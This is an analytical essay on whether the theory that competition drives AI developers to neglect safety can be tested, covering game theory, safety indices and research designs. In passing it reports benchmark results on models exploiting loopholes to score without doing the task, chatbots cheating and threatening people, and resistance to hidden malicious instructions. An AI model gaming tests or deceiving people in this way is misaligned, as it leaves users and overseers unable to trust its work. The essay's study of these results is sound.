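Several writers have raised versions of this objection to Scott Alexander's essay on Moloch. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the theory predicts far more ruin than the world contains. If competitors must sacrifice everything that can be traded for an advantage, very little of value should be left by now. Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's fourteen examples. Growers don't keep poisoning the coffee. Most countries spend a reasonable share of their income on defence, and the United States has long complained that its allies spend too little. Local governments pass rules that businesses dislike all the time. Scientists have cooperated to challenge bad statistical methods.

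He condenses the argument in the next post of the series, *Perfect Competition*, where he says that perfect competition destroys all value except what competitors compete on, so competition must be imperfect because value remains. Perfect competition requires large numbers of buyers and sellers, identical products, full knowledge, and free entry and exit, and no real market quite meets these conditions. The market for the most capable AI systems is far from meeting them, with a few large developers and enormous costs of entry. Little about AI follows from this, though, because two evenly matched developers can put each other under great competitive pressure even in a market that is far from perfectly competitive.

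Mowshowitz's list refutes the claim that competition always destroys whatever it can. But the list only shows that the world is better than total ruin. To measure the effect of competition, we would have to compare the world with one that has less competition. For example, a defence budget of 2 per cent of national income may look reasonable and still be twice what rival countries would have chosen together.

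His complaint that the theory predicts too much ruin also shows that the theory is not always empty, since a false prediction is still a prediction. If the theory assumes that nothing restrains competition, it rules out many outcomes, including some that have happened. It rules out nothing, though, if its defenders can add a restraint whenever they need one. A theory that names its restraints and states when they hold would fall between these extremes.

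Mowshowitz adds that people who expect perfect competition can help to bring it about. Expectations can also be self-fulfilling in the trust version of North and South's game, where a company hurries if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is below 0.6. Telling everyone that a race is inevitable could therefore start one. An outside observer would find it hard to distinguish such a race from one caused by the payoffs alone.

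A dialogue written in response to Alexander's essay makes a different complaint, about using "Moloch" as an explanation. Carl tells his friend Allen about another Canaanite god, Mot, who stands for the lack of technology and is to blame whenever a patient has a disease that nobody can cure yet. Allen objects that no single force holds technology back, because lacking it is the normal state of the world and progress is hard. Carl agrees, and asks why the same isn't true of coordination. Allen replies that people could just agree to act together. Carl thinks coordination is harder than technology, because the last few centuries have produced many inventions but much less progress in trust between people or in the competence of governments. He is happy to keep Moloch as a rallying cry, but he wants to stop treating it as a cause.

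Carl's point is strong against anyone who says that AI companies neglect safety because they lack coordination. A condition that is always present can't explain why one company is careful and another isn't. North and South hurried when hurrying alone gave an 80 per cent chance of finishing first and were careful when it gave 60 per cent, though they had no agreement in either case. The change in competitive pressure explains the difference. Carl's point is much weaker against a model of this kind, which identifies a particular payoff and predicts what happens when it changes.

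The economics blog Nintil, in a 2015 reply to Alexander, argues that he mixes several different problems. One of his examples is the dollar auction, in which people bid for a dollar and the runner-up also has to pay. Bidders can end up paying far more than a dollar, but only if they fail to see where the auction leads, so explaining it to them solves the problem. Sweatshop owners who pay little because they don't care about their workers are not in a trap either, since they are getting what they want.

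These distinctions lead to different predictions for AI. If managers neglect a danger because they don't understand it, a clear demonstration should change what they do even if their rivals change nothing. If they understand the danger but competition keeps them from acting alone, the demonstration should make them ask for a rule that binds everyone. If they don't care about the danger, the demonstration should have neither effect. Nintil's author concludes that whether races to the bottom happen is an empirical question, and cites studies of labour and pollution rules whose findings conflict.

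Both critics make an exception for future AI. Mowshowitz says that his reassurance would not hold against an artificial general intelligence, and Nintil's author sets superintelligence aside as a problem nobody knows how to solve. These exceptions cover a world in which such systems already exist. The companies building them today hire staff, sell to customers and answer to courts, so the criticisms apply to these companies as much as to coffee growers.

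The same charge has come up in the debate about whether AI will kill everyone. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's theory explains data only after the fact. Barnett and his co-authors run Mechanize, an AI company whose work their critics call dangerous, so they have a stake in the answer, but their standard is fair. They ask what the theory predicts about the AI systems people already use, and whether a rival theory predicts it equally well, which doesn't require proof from a superintelligence that does not exist yet. Yudkowsky and Soares cite chatbots cheating, threatening people and praising Hitler as signs of "alien drives", but Barnett and his co-authors reply that people do all these things too.

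This standard should be easier for the race-to-the-bottom theory to meet, because the theory concerns companies and governments that are competing now. It would lose that advantage if its defenders answered every case that didn't fit by saying that the real race has not started yet.

### Are the restraints stated in advance?

Alexander listed his restraints in the original essay in 2014, before most of today's leading AI companies existed, so he did not add them to answer these critics. The four restraints are spare resources, physical limits, competition to provide things people value, and coordination. Mowshowitz thinks the list is incomplete, which is worrying because defenders of the theory could explain away any contrary result by adding another restraint. Even a complete list would help only if someone could tell whether a restraint was present before looking at what the competitors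 did.

Competition to provide things people value passes this test fairly well. In Alexander's example, coffee plantations compete for American customers, so they can't let the coffee taste bad. But he expects the growers to use a pesticide that raises yields and makes customers ill if the customers don't know about it and the government hasn't regulated it. Mowshowitz quotes the passage as an example of undue gloom, but it contains a usable prediction that competition erodes the qualities buyers can't see and protects those they can. An AI developer under pressure would therefore cut the tests that only its own staff know about before the tests that customers can check. Nintil objects that an independent laboratory, the government or consumers may find out about the pesticide and sue, so a patient grower would avoid it. The prediction therefore also depends on how soon discovery is likely,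 which someone could estimate beforehand.

Coordination fails the test if it means only that the competitors somehow managed to get along. Alexander describes 1,000 fish farms that share a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's pollution costs every farm $1 a month, so when they all pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms use one, each earns $700. If one farm then switches its filter off, it earns $999 and the others earn $699 each. Alexander expects the farms to switch off their filters one by one until the lake is as polluted as before.

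Nintil suggests a contract that takes effect only once every farmer has signed it, and that a court then enforces with fines. Under this contract, each farmer chooses between earning 700 dollars and earning nothing, so all of them should sign, unless one holds out for a bribe. Someone who explains a dirty lake by the incentive to cheat, and a clean lake by coordination, has predicted neither. But we can check whether there is a contract and a court before looking at the water. If the lake is clean without them, or dirty despite them, that would be evidence against the theory.

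Spare resources are a harder restraint to test. Alexander compares the present age to the time after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when there is briefly more food than the animals there can eat. He doesn't say how much surplus is enough, and it's unclear whether a surplus slows AI companies down or speeds them up. A company with billions in the bank can afford to delay a release, but investors may have supplied the money so that it can move faster. The restraint can be tested only if somebody first decides whether such money counts as spare.

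Physical limits apply where neglecting safety brings no advantage, for instance because an untested system doesn't work. Claims about where such a limit lies can be wrong. Alexander holds that the brutal slavery of the American South was probably inefficient and survived partly because officials blocked more profitable arrangements. Nintil replies that economic historians have mostly concluded that it was efficient. Historians can settle this from plantation records without knowing how any race turned out, and an auxiliary assumption needs to be testable independently in this way.

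Alexander's idea of intensity also risks being circular. He says that competitors lose everything when competition is intense enough, and less when it isn't. If an observer judges intensity by how much the competitors lost, his claim is true by definition. Dafoe's definition of competitive pressure avoids this problem because it uses a developer's chance of winning, not how safe the developer turned out to be.

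### Repeated games permit almost anything

Nintil's author also argues that one-off prisoner's dilemmas are rare, and that people who meet repeatedly tend to cooperate. The mathematics supports only part of this. Suppose North and South play their original game repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *δ* of the same payoff now. The fraction is low if the companies are impatient or there may not be a next round. North announces that it will be careful until South hurries, and will hurry in every round after that.

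If South is always careful, it earns 50 in every round, which is worth 50/(1 − *δ*) in total. If it hurries, it earns 56 once and 35 in every later round, because North hurries too. That is worth 56 + 35*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Being careful is at least as good when

50 ≥ 56(1 − *δ*) + 35*δ*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 2/7, or about 0.29.

Two rather impatient companies can therefore keep each other careful without a regulator or any change in the payoffs. But hurrying in every round is still an equilibrium at any *δ*, since neither company gains by being careful alone. If *δ* is high enough, the companies could also be careful only in every other round. Or South could hurry in every fourth round while North is always careful, which would give South an average of 51.5 per round and North 42.5. At a *δ* of 0.7, North would accept this if the alternative were 35 in every round from then on.

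Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it. According to the theorem, if the players are patient enough, almost any average payoffs possible in the game can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. In this game that amount is 35. Even a researcher who knew all of North and South's payoffs could not predict whether two patient companies would be careful always, never or on alternate rounds. If the payoffs haven't been measured, the theory rules out even less, because the researcher can also choose payoffs that fit the outcome.

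So the folk theorem doesn't show that repetition leads to cooperation, as Nintil's author hopes, and it doesn't support the view that competitors are doomed. A few outcomes are still impossible. North will not stay careful forever against a rival that always hurries, because it would earn 20 per round when it could earn at least 35. And if *δ* is below 2/7, hurrying in every round is the only equilibrium. For example, if every round has an 80 per cent chance of being the last, *δ* can't be higher than 0.2, so no threat about the future can keep the companies careful.

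If both companies know exactly which round is the last, they will hurry in it, because there is no later round in which they could be punished. They will then hurry in the second-to-last round too, because nothing they do there can change what happens in the last. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. *Perfect Competition* compares this to how expecting ruinous competition can produce it.

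Companies that expect to sell rival chatbots for decades can reward and punish each other over that time. AI may differ from ordinary business because developers may instead expect the first powerful system to end the competition, which would leave them less time to do so. A theory of repeated games therefore predicts that developers will be less careful if they believe that system is near. This prediction could be false, and testing it requires evidence about what the developers' leaders believe.

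### What can count as evidence

Defenders of the race theory can reply that some models, such as the payoff table for North and South, are meant only to show what is possible. This defence holds unless someone uses such a model to explain a particular event. Someone who says that a real company skipped its tests because of a race is making a claim about that company's payoffs and beliefs, and needs evidence for it.

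Unlike the bare idea of a race, a conditional prediction can be refuted. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose capability is public becomes less careful when its lead shrinks and nothing else changes. The effects of some other conditions differ between models, so a researcher has to decide which model applies before seeing the result. In practice, something else always changes along with the lead, and a researcher could blame a failed prediction on that. This excuse becomes less plausible if the prediction fails in many cases where the other changes have nothing in common.

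Evidence can also shift the odds between two theories without refuting either. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probability under one theory to its probability under the other. Suppose the rival to the race theory is that developers decide how much to test without regard to competitors. If the probability that a company will cut its testing this year is 0.5 under both theories, the ratio is 1, and a cut would leave the odds unchanged.

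Suppose instead that a cut has a probability of 0.8 under the race theory and 0.4 under its rival. A cut then doubles the odds in favour of the race theory. The probabilities of no cut are 0.2 and 0.6, so seeing no cut reduces the odds to a third. A person who started at even odds would give the race theory a probability of 67 per cent after a cut and 25 per cent after no cut. A cut can raise the theory's probability only because the absence of a cut would have lowered it.

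The same arithmetic shows how much evidence is lost when a restraint isn't measured. Suppose that under the race theory, a company short of money cuts its tests with probability 0.8 and a company with plenty of money cuts them with probability 0.2, while under the rival theory the probability is 0.5 in both cases. The last two columns show the number by which each observation multiplies the odds on the race theory.

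| What the researcher knows beforehand | Chance of a cut on the race theory | Chance of a cut on the rival theory | After a cut | After no cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company is short of money | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| The company has plenty of money | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Nothing, and both are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who checks the company's accounts before seeing the outcome learns something whatever the company does. A researcher who doesn't know the company's finances learns nothing from the outcome, because the race theory then gives the same forecast as its rival. If that researcher sees a cut and only then decides that the company was short of money, they claim a factor of 1.6 when the evidence supports a factor of 1. Popper criticized Adler for essentially the same mistake.

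In the earlier example, three cuts would multiply the odds by eight only if they were independent. AI companies watch one another, hire one another's staff and react to the same news, so three cuts in the week after a rival's release may be little more evidence than one. The probabilities are also a matter of judgement. Writing them down in advance doesn't make them right, but it stops whoever chose them from changing them afterwards.

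### Observations that a sharper theory would forbid

A falsifiable version of the race theory would apply only to developers that meet three conditions: coming first is worth much more to them than coming second, customers and regulators cannot see the safety effort in question, and the developers have no enforceable agreement with their rivals. It would predict that when competitive pressure on such a developer rises, its safety effort falls below what it would otherwise have been, even though the developer would prefer that all competitors, itself included, kept to a higher standard. Researchers would have to decide which developers qualify before looking at their safety records.

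A single exception would prove little, for the reason that Duhem and Quine gave. But if any of these patterns appeared across a good number of cases, the theory would be in serious difficulty:

- Competitive pressure rises on some developers for reasons unrelated to safety, and they go on spending as much on safety as similar developers whose situation has not changed.
- The advantage of coming first shrinks, perhaps because the companies have agreed to share their profits, and they become less careful. All four of the models compared earlier predict the reverse.
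- A leader pulls far ahead, everyone can see that it has, and it cuts its own tests further. Recklessness by a desperate laggard would not count, because some of the models predict it.
- Developers under pressure cut the tests that customers can check as deeply as the tests that customers never see.
- Developers that expect their rivals to cut corners are no more likely to do so themselves than developers that expect their rivals to be careful.
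- Developers working on equally dangerous systems take more care when they believe that the race is nearly over than when they expect it to last for decades.
- A rule that bound every competitor lapses, and the developers keep to the old standard for years although dropping it would save them time.
- Developers privately oppose an enforceable rule that would hold all of them to a higher standard and leave their relative positions unchanged. Their safety effort might still be far too low for the public, but they would not be in a trap.

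## How can safety effort and competitive pressure be measured?

Most of these predictions concern how much effort developers put into safety and how much their chance of winning would rise if they put in less. Developers don't publish either quantity, so researchers have to estimate both from things they can see, such as release dates, test reports and benchmark scores. All of these can change for reasons unrelated to safety or competition, and companies control many of them.

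### Seven measures of safety effort

| Measure | Who can observe it | How a company could game it | Effort or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days between a finished model and its release | The company, since outsiders usually know only the release date | Call the model finished early and keep changing it | Effort, roughly |
| Share of staff or computing power given to safety | The company, and anyone with access to its records | Relabel ordinary product work as safety | Effort |
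| Tests run and published | Anyone can read the published tests, but only the company knows the rest | Run many easy tests, or publish only the flattering ones | Effort, though the scores are results |
| Delay of the safety report | Anyone | Publish a thin report on time, or call the model a minor update | Effort spent on disclosure |
| Strictness of stated thresholds | Anyone | Use vague words | Neither, since a threshold is a promise |
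| Commitments kept | Anyone for public acts, and staff for the rest | Promise little, or rewrite a promise before breaking it | Effort |
| Incidents | Users, journalists, courts and the company | Settle claims in private, or stop looking for problems | Result |

Even the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it is hard to measure, because several events could count as finishing. Suppose North stops training a model on 1 March. Its employees start using it on 15 March, outside testers get access on 1 April, engineers make their last changes on 20 April, and the model goes on sale on 1 May. Counting from each of the first four events to the release gives 61, 47, 30 and 11 days.

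Real releases are just as untidy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed nine AI companies for its scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI said that outsiders finished their safety tests after many teams inside the company had started using the model. Google DeepMind said that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final tests and the release. The number of days spent testing is also a poor measure of the amount of work. Forty people testing for four weeks put in 160 person-weeks, more than the 120 that ten people put in over twelve weeks.

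The share of staff or computing power devoted to safety comes closer to the definition of safety effort, but companies rarely disclose it. Five companies replied to the survey, but only China's Z.ai gave a number (ten or more) when asked how many technical staff work mainly on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their size. Z.ai's team works on things like stopping users from getting round a chatbot's safeguards. In Dafoe's terms, much of this is safety that helps a developer compete, so competition might well increase it.

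Some published ratios don't measure this share. *Racing Dynamics*, an online report on competition in AI, puts the industry's ratio of capability spending to safety spending at 10,000 to 1. That figure is $100 billion a year of investment in AI capability divided by $10 million of public funding for safety, so it leaves out the developers' own spending on safety.

Published tests are easy to count, but companies influence which ones appear. OpenAI told the Institute that outside testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release tests, and that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, the documents that describe a model's risks. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries of outside tests. If a company publishes ten tests, readers can't tell whether it ran ten or thirty.

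The number of days between a model's release and its safety report is easy to count if everyone agrees that a report is due. Google DeepMind regarded Gemini 3.0 Pro, not 3.1 Pro, as its last "new" flagship model under its safety framework, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. It published a full report with 3.0 Pro and a shorter summary with 3.1 Pro. That may be reasonable for a small update, but a researcher would have to decide whether the full report on 3.1 Pro was late or not needed.

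Thresholds are the levels of danger at which a company says it will add safeguards or stop. The Institute's reviewers found that companies rarely state them in numbers. A promise to act if a model raises amateurs' success rate at making a weapon from 5 to 20 per cent would be much easier to check than a promise to act if it helps them "significantly", which lets the company decide what is significant. Strictness also depends on who enforces the threshold. The reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group.

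Measuring safety effort by kept commitments favours companies that promise little. Google DeepMind said it had fully put its safety framework into practice, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially done so, and OpenAI said it was still in progress. Yet the reviewers graded OpenAI's framework above Google DeepMind's. Companies can also change what they promise. The Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. A count of broken promises could miss these changes, because a company can rewrite a pledge before breaking it.

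Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the weakened pledges as a sign that voluntary safety is eroding. The pledges are good evidence of what companies are willing to promise, but a company could weaken a pledge and keep testing as much as before. The Index's scoring of voluntary commitments has a similar problem because it gives some credit for signing them. Four companies with no published safety framework (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) earned a little credit this way.

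Incident counts measure harm directly, but they also depend on how many people use a system and how hard anyone looks for incidents. If a chatbot has 10 serious incidents among 100 million users one year and 15 among 300 million the next, the count rises by 50% even though the rate per user halves. A company that searches for misuse and reports it, as OpenAI does regularly, will seem to have more misuse than a company that doesn't look.

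Independent tests of finished models measure safety results without relying on the developers' own reports. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks run by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to score well without doing the task 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it processed. These results don't show how much effort each company put into safety, because a good score may come from months of safety work, from a generally more capable model, or from training on tasks like those in the test.

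### The safety and transparency indices

The AI Safety Index combines many such measures into one grade. The July 2026 edition covers 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing, using the survey answers and public evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute then averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2. The December 2025 grades come from the same scorecard, where the Institute reprints them.

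| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

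Of the eight companies graded both times, four got worse grades, three stayed level and Meta improved. OpenAI is one of the four whose grades fell, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the Institute itself calls the grade a C+ in one place. With seven reviewers and six areas, OpenAI received at most 42 grades, and raising four of them by a single step would have kept it at C+.

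The five companies that answered the survey also ranked highest. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may make a company look more careful. The Institute admits that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. xAI fell from D to F in the first edition for which it did not return the survey, so the missing response may explain part of the fall. Its conduct probably explains some of it too, as reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors.

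The Institute also changed its method between the two editions, adding a reviewer and two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use. A few indicators have little to do with safety effort, such as whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

The trend looks different when measured from 2024. In that year's edition, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies received a D+ or lower, including an F for Meta, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI's grade has therefore fallen since December 2025 but risen since 2024. Meta's grade rose from an F to a D+ over the same two years in which it weakened its pledge to pause.

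*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much developers disclose about their models and their business. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and other universities give each company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. In the latest edition, from December 2025, the mean score of 13 companies was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

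Much of the 17-point fall in the mean score in a year comes from scoring different companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney were new to the index and scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine companies averaged about 50, 8 points below the 2024 mean. The researchers also replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy, so part of the remaining fall may reflect stricter marking. But stricter marking can't easily explain why Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14 while IBM and Writer gained, since all five faced the same new indicators.

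Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, but only 30 per cent did in 2025. For Mistral and Anthropic, which had prepared reports the year before, the researchers had to collect the information themselves and may have missed things the companies would have pointed out.

Neither index measures competition. If every company's score drops in a year when the race intensifies, competition may be the cause, but so may stricter grading, more dangerous models or legal advice to disclose less because of lawsuits. A rise in scores doesn't refute the race theory either. In the earlier example, Alder's safety effort doubled even though competition kept it below what it would otherwise have been.

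Differences between companies can be more informative because the same graders score every company in an edition on the same indicators. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* argues from the wide gaps between companies that transparency must depend mainly on each company's own priorities, not on industry-wide incentives. Pressure that affects every company equally can't explain why IBM scores 95 and xAI 14, but it could still have lowered all their scores. The pressure may also differ between companies.

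The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses received, on average, about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models. This fits Alexander's prediction that competition protects the qualities buyers can check, since business customers can demand documents that ordinary users would never read. But there are only four such companies, so IBM's very high score may account for much of the difference.

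The scores may also change the behaviour they measure. The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades partly to counteract competition, by putting companies' reputations at risk. If this works, companies will improve whatever the Institute grades and perhaps neglect the rest. A rising score could then mean that the pressure to race has weakened, that the grades have offset it, or that companies have moved effort from ungraded to graded work.

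### Measures of competitive pressure

Competitive pressure is hard to observe because it depends on what would happen if North moved some effort from safety to speed, and North may never do so. Its managers may have an estimate, but outsiders have to rely on signs such as a small gap between the leading models.

Judged by the gap between leading models, competitive pressure is high. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* calls these models "nearly indistinguishable". However, the size of the gap depends on the index used. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research institute, but trails it by three points on Artificial Analysis's index. Measured gaps also shrink when tests become too easy. Two models that score 97 and 98 per cent look level, although the first makes 50 per cent more errors.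 A developer can also close the measured gap by training its model for the tests.

A company's safety choices can change the gap too. Suppose North's new model is three points better than South's, and South's improves by one point a month. If North spends two more months on tests, its lead on release day is only one point. A researcher who saw the extra testing alongside the smaller gap might conclude that close competition makes companies careful, when the extra testing actually caused the gap to shrink.

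Another measure of competitive pressure is how long the best model leads before a better one appears. Epoch AI put the median at about seven weeks in 2026. Anyone can calculate this from release dates and scores, but a company can affect it by timing its releases. It can also contradict what the capability gap suggests about competitive pressure.

Suppose two companies, North and South, are equally good and take turns releasing the best model, and each new model includes all the progress made up to that day. In the first year, progress is one point a month and a new leader appears every three months, so each leader starts three points ahead. In the second year, progress is two points a month and a new leader appears every two months, so each leader starts four points ahead. The companies are evenly matched in both years, but the shorter time on top suggests that competition has increased,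 while the larger lead suggests that it has decreased.

Prices are public, and falling prices can be a sign that companies are competing for customers, but prices can also fall because chips and methods have improved. If the cost of running a model halves and its price halves too, the developer keeps the same share of each sale as profit, and competition may not have changed. Profit margins would be a better measure, but outsiders rarely know a developer's costs, and a company with patient investors can sell at a loss for years. A price war is also a competition for current customers, which can be fierce even if developers don't believe that the first to build a far more powerful system will win everything.

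The number of frontier developers, meaning those with the most capable models, depends on the cutoff used. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, selected mainly by their rank on a public leaderboard but also to include several regions. It kept DeepSeek even though the company ranked outside the top ten at the time. The Transparency Index covers thirteen. Any such count is also a poor guide to competitive pressure, because developers far behind the leader add little pressure.

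Researchers might use funding dates, which usually become public, to identify weeks when a company was under more pressure. A company about to raise money or sell shares has a reason to appear ahead of its competitors. But companies choose when to raise money, and they may wait until they have good results to show investors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's first public share offering came soon after the release of Claude Fable 5.2. The company may have hurried the model for its investors, or chosen the date because the model was ready, or done neither. A share offering can also make managers more cautious, since a serious accident just before it would be very expensive.

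### Figures on testing times after ChatGPT

Some writers say that safety evaluations became 40 to 80 per cent shorter after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. If true, this would be among the most direct evidence that developers have cut safety effort. *Racing Dynamics* gives a detailed version of the claim. The last column of the table below shows the reduction calculated from the durations in weeks, comparing shortest with shortest and longest with longest.

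| Activity | Weeks, 2020–2022 | Weeks, 2023–2024 | Stated reduction | Reduction from the weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial safety evaluation | 12–16 | 4–6 | 68–70% | 63–67% |
| Red-team assessment (attempts to make the system misbehave) | 8–12 | 2–4 | 75–80% | 67–75% |
| Alignment testing (whether it does what its developers intend) | 20–24 | 6–8 | 68–75% | 67–70% |
| External review | 6–8 | 1–2 | 80–87% | 75–83% |

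The stated reductions don't match the numbers of weeks, which can't be traced to any measurement. *Racing Dynamics* names no company, model or test, and gives the table's source only as an "existing knowledge base page".

*Racing Dynamics* then says that RAND, an American research organisation, independently estimated that evaluation times had fallen by 40 to 60 per cent since 2023, and treats this as confirmation. But the reductions in its table are all 68 per cent or more, so the two sets of figures disagree. *Racing Dynamics* also doesn't name a publication for the RAND estimate or explain its method. There appears to be no primary source for either set of figures.

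Without a primary source, nobody can check which companies the figures cover, when the testing periods began and ended, or whether anyone measured anything. A striking number like this would probably spread whether or not testing had become shorter, so seeing it repeated should barely change anyone's confidence in the race theory. Several web pages that copy the number from one another provide no more evidence than one page does.

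Even accurate figures would not show that competition caused the shorter tests. *Racing Dynamics* calls the launch of ChatGPT a natural experiment, but the launch also brought developers new customers, more money and far more public attention, all of which could affect testing. Companies might also have shortened tests by hiring more testers or automating the work. A record of one named model's test dates, and of why its tests ended when they did, would be better evidence than the whole table.

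## Which research designs could isolate the effect of competition?

Suppose a reliable record showed that North cut its testing from eight weeks to three just after South launched a new model. North may have done this in response to the launch. But its managers may also have concluded that their model was harmless, or noticed that the last five weeks of tests never found anything. To isolate the effect of competition, a researcher has to find a situation in which these explanations predict different things.

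### Other explanations of weak and strong safety

| Conduct | Explanation | What it predicts that the race theory does not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak safety | The developer thinks the risk is small | Evidence of danger makes it more careful even if its rivals change nothing, and a rival's progress has no effect |
| | It values the benefits of early release more | It would hurry without rivals too, and it opposes a rule that would slow everyone down |
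| | Good safety methods don't exist yet | Effort is low even at a company with a large lead, and rises when a good method appears |
| | It has learned that a test was useless | It drops that test and keeps the others, and companies under no pressure drop it too |
| | Its management is poor | Its lapses don't follow its rivals' progress, and it makes similar mistakes where speed isn't at stake |
| Strong safety | It fears liability | Its effort follows court rulings, and is greatest where victims could trace the harm to it |
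| | Customers demand safety | It improves what customers can check, and does so more when it has to fight for them |
| | It wants rules that burden its rivals | It supports rules that cost its rivals more than itself, and loses interest in rules that don't |

Even a company with no rivals may release a model too early, because it ignores the harm that an unfinished model does to the public. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint marked as preliminary, separates this problem from the haste that a rival causes. In its main example, a model's quality after development time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*), and income loses about 10 per cent of its value for each unit of time the company waits. A company alone in the market chooses the *t* that maximises e^(−0.1*t*)(1 − e^(−*t*)), which is about 2.40. If there are two companies and the first to release gets 70 per cent of the market,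 the first release comes at 0.38. The best time for society, counting the harm done by unfinished models, is 2.64. The first release is therefore 2.26 units too early, and competition accounts for 2.02 of them. Qi assumes that society is just as impatient as the companies, so the other 0.24 comes entirely from ignoring harm to the public.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar split for the race to build very powerful AI, separating impatience, the danger that each developer imposes on others, and the contest itself. Both works calculate these shares from assumptions, but a research design has to estimate the contest's share from what companies do.

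Immature methods are a plausible excuse in some cases. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that OpenAI argued its framework required certain safeguards only for models that can work alone over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. The critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler replied that the framework's wording wasn't ambiguous. If the missing method was the real reason, we would expect OpenAI to adopt a good test once someone develops one, even if a rival is close behind.

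Customer demand is harder to separate from the race theory because companies compete to meet it. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better tools for making those models behave as intended. A launch by South could push North to drop two weeks of tests that nobody outside the company sees and add two weeks of work on qualities that customers notice. A researcher who measured only North's total testing time would find no effect, even though competition had caused both changes.

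People who suspect companies of wanting to burden their rivals point to cheap Chinese models. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke of King's College London finds it suspicious that American developers are asking for a slower pace just as these models undercut their prices, though she thinks their safety worries are also real. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how companies may race even though each expects the race to leave it worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says companies may therefore support common rules to relieve the pressure to give up safety.

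These accounts differ over which rules a company will support. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the law. Anthropic endorsed it too. Smaller rivals are exempt from most of the law, so the two companies' support is hard to explain as an attempt to burden them. But they may have backed it to prevent stricter rules, or because it would cost them little.

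*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) shows how a well-chosen comparison can separate two explanations for incomplete disclosure. Zhu compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 75 per cent of 306 changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Where a company had published its own account of a revision, that account failed to identify 70 per cent of the weakenings and 52 per cent of the strengthenings. If the writers simply overlooked details, they should have missed both kinds of change equally often. The gap fits better with companies publicising their promises and saying less about loosening them. Language models did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu checked it independently. The study also didn't test competition, and every explanation of weak safety in the table could account for the weakening.

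### Event studies around a rival's launch

An event study compares what happens just before and just after an event. Researchers have already used this method to study how investors react to AI launches. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines share prices around 29 launches by leading developers and 36 by others, in windows of two to six trading days. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) covers 47 models. But nobody appears to have published an event study, or a study using the related difference-in-differences method, that measures how competition changes AI developers' safety effort.

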